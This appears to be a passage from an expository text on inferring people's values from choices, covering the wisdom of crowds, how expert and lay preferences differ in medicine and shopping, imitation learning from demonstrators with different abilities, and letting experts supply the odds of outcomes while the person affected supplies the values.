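In many tasks, a majority vote of ordinary people does as well as one taken among a smaller group of specialists. In the election study by Rutchick and colleagues, individual participants called 61% of races correctly, and their majority vote called 79%. The 32 participants who described themselves as extremely knowledgeable did better individually, at 68%, but their majority vote reached only 77%. A majority vote among the top scorers on the politics quiz was right on 80% of races, almost the same as the whole group. Combining the votes made individual knowledge matter less, presumably because many individual errors cancelled out.

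On football, however, the students were right 53% of the time individually and 54% as a majority, so combining their votes barely helped. The majority vote among football journalists and commentators was right on 65% of games. Either most of the students knew too little for voting to improve their accuracy much, or they shared the same misconceptions.

For numerical estimates, averaging comes with a guarantee. For any set of guesses,

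(error of the average)² = average of the individual squared errors − variance of the guesses.

If three people guess that a jar of 100 sweets holds 90, 110 and 130, the average guess is 110, and its squared error is 100. This equals the average of the individual squared errors, 367, minus the variance of the guesses, 267. Because variance is never negative, the squared error of the average guess can never be larger than the average individual squared error, but it may still be larger than the best individual's.

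Famous successes can make crowds look more accurate than they usually are. In a contest to guess the weight of an ox, the crowd's estimate was off by less than 1%. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) reports that among professional economic forecasters, the crowd beat most of its members in fewer than 70% of experiments. In *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds*, Nobre and Fontanari (2020) asked people to estimate the number of sweets in a jar, the length of a paper strip and the number of pages in a book. The average beat most individuals each time, but some of the averages were inaccurate. They suspect that crowds owe their reputation to the attention their successes get.

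Discussion can make a crowd's estimates more accurate if it takes place in separate groups that remain independent. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, asked 5,180 people at a live event to estimate quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Some then discussed the questions in small groups and agreed on answers. Averaging the answers of just four groups gave a more accurate estimate than averaging thousands of individual ones. Group members could correct one another, and a mistake that took hold in one group couldn't spread to the others.

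The log-odds rule implies that a majority vote is best when voters are independent, equally accurate and better than chance. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* adds that crowds are especially useful when relevant knowledge is widely spread and nobody can tell in advance who has it. Questions about what people want often fit that description. Each park visitor knows better than a botanist how tiring the detour is, so surveying visitors is a good way to find out how tiring it is on average, but a poor way to find out whether trampled flowers recover.

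## When experts mislead

A botanist knows whether trampled flowers recover, so an observer could recommend whichever route the botanist takes through the park. The argument for this is that experts know more about the consequences of each option and want what other people want, so their choices show what everyone would choose with the same knowledge.

Ordinary people's choices reflect v + b, the common value plus the shared bias. Experts without the bias choose according to v + d, where d is the average amount by which their personal values differ from everyone else's. Subtracting the experts' result from ordinary people's leaves b − d. If d is zero, this difference is the shared bias, which ordinary people's choices alone can't reveal. Otherwise, the observer will mistake a difference in values for an error.

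### Pharmacists and painkillers

The best evidence for copying experts comes from shopping. In 2013, a large American pharmacy chain charged $6.29 for 100 Bayer aspirin tablets and $1.99 for 100 tablets of its own brand, with the same dose and active ingredient. *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues, 2015) examined whether people who know more about medicines still pay the extra, using several years of American households' purchase records and surveys of the shoppers' jobs and knowledge. On average, national brands made up 26% of the headache pills that households bought, but 8.5% in households where a pharmacist did most of the shopping.

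Pharmacists differ from other shoppers in more than knowledge, so the researchers compared purchases from the same chain, in the same area and quarter, and adjusted for income, age, race, household composition and home ownership. With these controls, pharmacists and physicians were still 15 percentage points more likely to buy the store brand. Staff discounts and free samples don't explain this, because the effect was almost as large among shoppers who were not currently employed. General education doesn't either, since lawyers bought fewer store brands than pharmacists, physicians or nurses did. Knowledge seems to account for most of the difference, because the effect of working in health care shrank by more than 70% and was no longer statistically significant among shoppers who could name every active ingredient and believed store brands to be just as safe.

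The effect was largely confined to the experts' own field, as one would expect if skill varies by topic. Health workers were no more likely than others to buy store-brand salt, sugar or baking soda, but chefs were 12 percentage points more likely. Experts don't always contradict the majority. Across 241 food and drink categories, being a chef lowered the chance of buying a national brand by only 2% on average.

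These figures don't show whether ordinary shoppers are biased or merely careless. In the Boltzmann model, the log-odds of choosing the store brand are 1.05 for the average household and 2.38 for pharmacists. If β = 1 for everyone, the difference could be explained by ordinary shoppers sharing a bias of 1.33 towards national brands. It could also be explained without any bias if pharmacists' β were 2.3 times as high as other shoppers'. Bronnenberg and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates cover every way in which experts decide differently, including knowing which facts matter.

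They also state that their conclusion assumes a brand's true benefits are the same for informed and uninformed shoppers. In support, they show that health workers and other shoppers choose similar active ingredients and similar forms, such as tablets or gelcaps. The assumption is more plausible for painkillers than for many other choices, because almost everyone wants the same thing from an aspirin. In other settings, informed choosers may want different things from other people, just as employees who choose consistently may differ from those who follow a default.

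### When experts want different things

In medicine, researchers can test this directly by giving doctors and patients the same choices. Xiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Is There Any Difference in Preferences Between Patients and Physicians?*, asked 1,784 Chinese patients with type 2 diabetes and 168 physicians to choose between pairs of imaginary drugs. They estimated how much each feature of a drug affected each group's choices.

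| Feature of the drug | Weight for patients | Weight for physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Largest reduction in blood sugar instead of the smallest | 1.18 | 0.35 |
| No risk of dangerously low blood sugar instead of a 30% risk | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Protects the heart | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Pill instead of injection | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Each extra 100 yuan (about $14) a month | −0.40 | −0.11 |

The two groups may have chosen with different precision, so only the ratios within each column can be compared between them. Protecting the heart was worth 0.7 times as much as the largest reduction in blood sugar to patients, and 2.7 times as much to physicians. Patients would pay 277 yuan a month for the protection, while physicians thought it reasonable for patients to pay 864.

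Some of this gap may come from differences in knowledge. Patients who underestimate their risk of heart disease will undervalue protection from it, and the physicians' weights may be closer to what those patients would want if they knew more. Cost is different, because patients have to pay and know what they can afford. The largest group of patients (31%) chose mainly on cost, and Xiang and colleagues found no matching group of physicians. A system that copied the physicians would recommend drugs that many patients would rather not pay for.

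Differences also appear when the question itself states the outcomes. In one study covered by the review *Differences between physician and patient preferences for cancer treatments*, 80% of physicians and 50% of patients chose 24 months of life with a 36% risk of severe side effects over 3 months free of pain. For only one extra month, 15% of physicians and 17% of patients accepted a similar risk. In another study in the review, patients would give up 34% of their remaining life expectancy to avoid a major bowel operation, while physicians would give up only 14%.

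Patients are sometimes more willing than doctors to accept treatment. *Differences between perspectives of physicians and patients on anticoagulation* (Devereaux, Anderson and colleagues, 2001) reports interviews with 63 physicians and 61 patients about atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. Drugs that prevent clots lower the risk of stroke but raise the risk of bleeding. The patients would take these drugs for a smaller reduction in stroke risk than the physicians required, and would tolerate more bleeding. The physicians also varied considerably in how much bleeding they thought acceptable, so the advice would depend on which of them an observer consulted.

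Disagreement of this kind is common. Harrison, Milbers and colleagues (2017), in *Do patients and health care providers have discordant preferences*, reviewed experiments that gave patients and providers similar choices. The two groups' preferences differed in 12 studies, partly matched in 28, and agreed in only 4.

An observer who still wants to copy doctors must decide whether to copy what they choose for themselves or what they recommend. In *Physicians Recommend Different Treatments for Patients Than They Would Choose for Themselves*, Ubel, Angott and Zikmund-Fisher (2011) randomly assigned American physicians to decide as the patient or to advise one, choosing between a treatment with a better chance of survival and one with fewer unpleasant effects. *Do Surgeons Treat Their Patients Like They Would Treat Themselves?* made a similar comparison for operations, and *Therapy Preferences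 in Melanoma Treatment* did so for an intensive cancer treatment with a 1% chance of helping.

| Who chose, and which option | For themselves | For a patient |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians: higher death rate, fewer side effects (colon cancer) | 37.8% | 24.5% |
| Physicians: higher death rate, fewer side effects (avian flu) | 62.9% | 48.5% |
| Surgeons: surgery | 38.5% | 44.2% |
| Physicians: intensive melanoma treatment | 7% | 3% |
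| Healthy members of the public: intensive melanoma treatment | 10% | 21% |

Because the physicians were randomly assigned, differences in knowledge can't explain the gaps in the first two rows. The physicians' role must have changed their answers, but the results don't show which answer is the better guide. A doctor's own choice reflects that doctor's tastes, while a recommendation may reflect what the doctor thinks patients want, or a wish to avoid blame if the patient dies.

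### When experts have different abilities

Someone who shares an expert's values may still be wrong to copy the expert. Suppose that each minute on a ski slope has a reward of −1 and each fall a reward of −20. A steep run takes 5 minutes and a gentle one takes 12, and nobody falls on the gentle run, so its reward is −12. A strong skier falls on the steep run 1% of the time, for an average reward of −5.2, so the steep run is better. A novice falls there 60% of the time, for an average reward of −17, so the gentle run is better.

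An observer who assumes that everyone falls 60% of the time will find the two skiers' choices contradictory, because the strong skier's choice would imply that the penalty for falling is less than 11.7 and the novice's that it is more than 11.7. The contradiction disappears once the observer uses each skier's own chance of falling. The strong skier's choice then shows only that the penalty is below 700, which fits the novice's choice and the true penalty of 20.

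Cao and Sadigh (2021), in *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations from Agents with Varying Dynamics*, address this problem for robots. They give the example of three cars heading for the same goal, of which one can turn freely, one can turn only at right angles and one can't turn at all. The best route differs for each car. Their method therefore gives every demonstration the weight

w = feasibility × optimality.

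To measure feasibility, the method has the learner try to follow the demonstrated path in a simulator. The score is 1 if the learner stays close to the path and falls to 0 as the average distance from it grows. Optimality is

exp(−(G − G*)² / 2σ²),

where G is the demonstration's total reward, G* is the highest total among feasible demonstrations that began nearby, and σ sets how quickly the score falls. Comparing only nearby starts prevents a demonstrator from getting credit for having begun close to the goal. A brilliant demonstration that the learner can't follow gets a weight near zero, and so does a clumsy one that it can.

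In one test, a robot arm with three degrees of freedom had to learn to move an object past an obstacle. Of the 1,000 demonstrations, 1% were good ones from the same kind of arm, 49.5% were poor ones from that kind of arm, and 49.5% were good ones from an arm with seven degrees of freedom. The full method did much better than versions that used only one of the two scores, both in simulation and on a real arm.

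The method requires the total reward of every demonstration, so it can't be used as it stands to discover what people value. Filtering out infeasible demonstrations also doesn't help when the demonstrator is less able than the learner. A strong skier could follow the novice down the gentle run perfectly but would waste 7 minutes. *Learning Feasibility to Imitate Demonstrators with Different Dynamics* (2021) leaves this case to future work.

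### When experts are teaching

People who know that someone is learning from them may act differently. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) describes a person who can reach a goal equally well across grass or along a pavement. If walking on the grass is allowed, someone who only wants to reach the goal is equally likely to take either route, while someone who is teaching always takes the grass to show that it is allowed.

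Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that the grass is off limits, then sees someone take the pavement. That probability rises to 67% if the observer assumes the person is simply walking, and to 100% if the observer assumes the person is teaching. Mistaking a teacher for an ordinary walker therefore leaves the observer less certain than the evidence warrants. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because the observer becomes certain that the grass is off limits and is wrong a third of the time.

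Milli and Dragan prove that a literal reading of a teacher is never worse than a pedagogic reading of a non-teacher, provided that the person and the learner share a goal and teaching does not harm a literal learner. A literal learner does at least as well with a teacher as with a non-teacher, because the teacher chooses more informative actions. With a non-teacher, a literal learner does at least as well as one who expects teaching, because the literal learner's assumption is correct.

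They tested this with data from 60 people who had crossed grids of coloured tiles, some of whom knew that a learner would watch. Those people, the teachers, visited more of the safe colours and often looped over the same safe tiles. The observer in this test only had to work out which colours were safe. An observer who also considered whether people enjoyed certain colours might have taken the loops as a sign of enjoyment.

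Reading the teachers literally was slightly more accurate than reading them as teachers, although the difference could be due to chance. One reason is that people taught in different ways, and the teaching model described only 70% of them better than the literal model did. In simulations, this mixture lowered accuracy to 90% for a learner who expected teaching, which explains only part of the shortfall.

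A model that predicts people's behaviour better can be worse at inferring their rewards. Milli and Dragan prove this with an example in which one reward function is twice as common in the data as another, but the learner initially treats them as equally likely. With the right starting probabilities, the better predictor in their example would also infer rewards better. The result still matters because nobody knows the right starting probabilities for what people want.

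### Shared habits and unstable judgments

Experts who trained or work together may share habits, and log-odds weights would then count one habit many times. *Physicians' views and knowledge on the antibiotic treatment of pneumonia* describes an Israeli survey in which over two-thirds of physicians would not want a feeding tube for themselves if they had advanced dementia and trouble feeding. It suggests that doctors' decisions for patients depend partly on social norms, the health system, their workplace and pressure from families, and that doctors feel free of these when they decide for themselves. *Oncologists vary in their willingness to undertake anti-cancer therapies* cites a breast cancer trial that enrolled few patients because of the physicians' characteristics and values, not for medical or scientific reasons. Neither finding isolates the effect of training, which would require comparing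 experts who know the same facts but trained in different places.

Experts can also disagree with their own earlier judgments. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine experts, three in language technology and six in the IT industry. The experts scored business proposals that AI systems had generated from patents, rating each on technical validity, innovativeness, specificity, the need for the product, market size and competitive advantage. About three months later, they scored some of the proposals again. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 37.5% rose and 25% fell, all by one point.

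A model that reproduced every first score would therefore have matched only 37.5% of the second ones. The result is tentative, because Lin and colleagues don't say how many scores the experts repeated, and these percentages could come from as few as eight repeated scores. No score moved by more than a point, so the experts' broad opinions may have been more stable than their exact scores.

Lin and colleagues measured differences between the experts only indirectly, by how well a language model with 8 billion parameters could predict each expert's scores. Without examples, the model matched 34% of one expert's scores but only 2% of another's. After training on each expert's scores, it matched between 22% and 46% of them. The experts' explanations of their criteria rarely helped. When the researchers added these explanations to a method that edits the model directly, accuracy rose by 2 points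 for one expert, stayed the same for another and fell for the other seven, by as much as 13 points. The experts may have relied on knowledge they couldn't put into words. They also wrote the explanations after scoring, so they may have been rationalising.

The edited model predicted technical validity, market size and specificity far better (33% to 36%) than competitive advantage, need and innovativeness (4% to 10%). Lin and colleagues attribute the gap to the outside knowledge and value judgments that the last three criteria require. This explanation doesn't fit market size well, because judging market size usually takes outside knowledge too.

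A developer who treats one expert's scores as the truth would train a system on that expert's standards from one occasion. Asking several experts for scores, twice each, would show how much a score depends on the expert and the day. But neither this nor log-odds weights can show whose standard is right, because for a quality such as innovativeness there may be no single right answer.

### Separating means from ends

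A practical compromise is to defer to experts on what an option will lead to, and to the people affected on how good that would be. The value of option x to person i is then

Σ P(outcome | x, i) × rᵢ(outcome), summed over the possible outcomes.

Experts supply the probabilities and the person supplies the rewards. The probabilities also depend on the person, since a novice skier falls more often. *Trade-offs between overall survival and side effects* makes the same division for breast cancer, where professionals know more about treatments and patients know more about their own priorities. *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* (2012) argues that choosing the right treatment takes an accurate "preference diagnosis" as well as a medical one.

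Suppose doctors estimate that a drug would prevent 2 disabling strokes and cause 4 major bleeds among 1,000 people. In *Japanese Patients’ and Physicians’ Preferences for Anticoagulant Use in Atrial Fibrillation*, patients considered a disabling stroke 2.6 times as important as a major bleed outside the skull. For someone with those values, the drug is worth taking because it prevents harm equal to 5.2 bleeds and causes 4. Someone who accepts the same medical facts but considers a stroke only 1.5 times as bad as a bleed should refuse it, because it prevents harm equal to only 3 bleeds.

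The main objection is that experts rarely provide facts free of value judgments. In *Patient and general practitioner attitudes to taking medication to prevent cardiovascular disease*, doctors said how high a patient's risk had to be before they would prescribe preventive drugs. One prescribed them at a risk of 3%, though he wouldn't take such drugs himself, and another prescribed them only above 30%. A patient who hears "your risk is high enough to need treatment" may take this as a medical fact, but it includes the doctor's opinion of how much benefit justifies taking pills for years. Asking the doctor for the risk with and without the drug would remove some of that opinion.

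Sometimes the facts depend on what people believe. Bronnenberg and colleagues point out that a national-brand painkiller may work better for people who expect it to. If that expectation gives a shopper extra relief worth $6, paying $4.30 more for Bayer is a good choice. A pharmacist who convinces the shopper that the two brands are identical may remove that relief and leave the shopper $1.70 worse off. The pharmacist is right to choose the store brand for personal use, but that choice doesn't show what was best for the shopper.

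Careful interviews can separate facts from values more cleanly. *Values and preferences in oral anticoagulation in patients with atrial fibrillation* presents a plan to show patients and clinicians the same descriptions of strokes, bleeding and treatment, and to ask everyone to assume that these were accurate and complete. Any remaining difference in their choices would then be more likely to come from values. However, whoever writes the descriptions may leave out an outcome that matters to patients. The interviewers would therefore ask whether the descriptions matched each participant's own view of the decision, so that patients could mention what the clinicians had missed.
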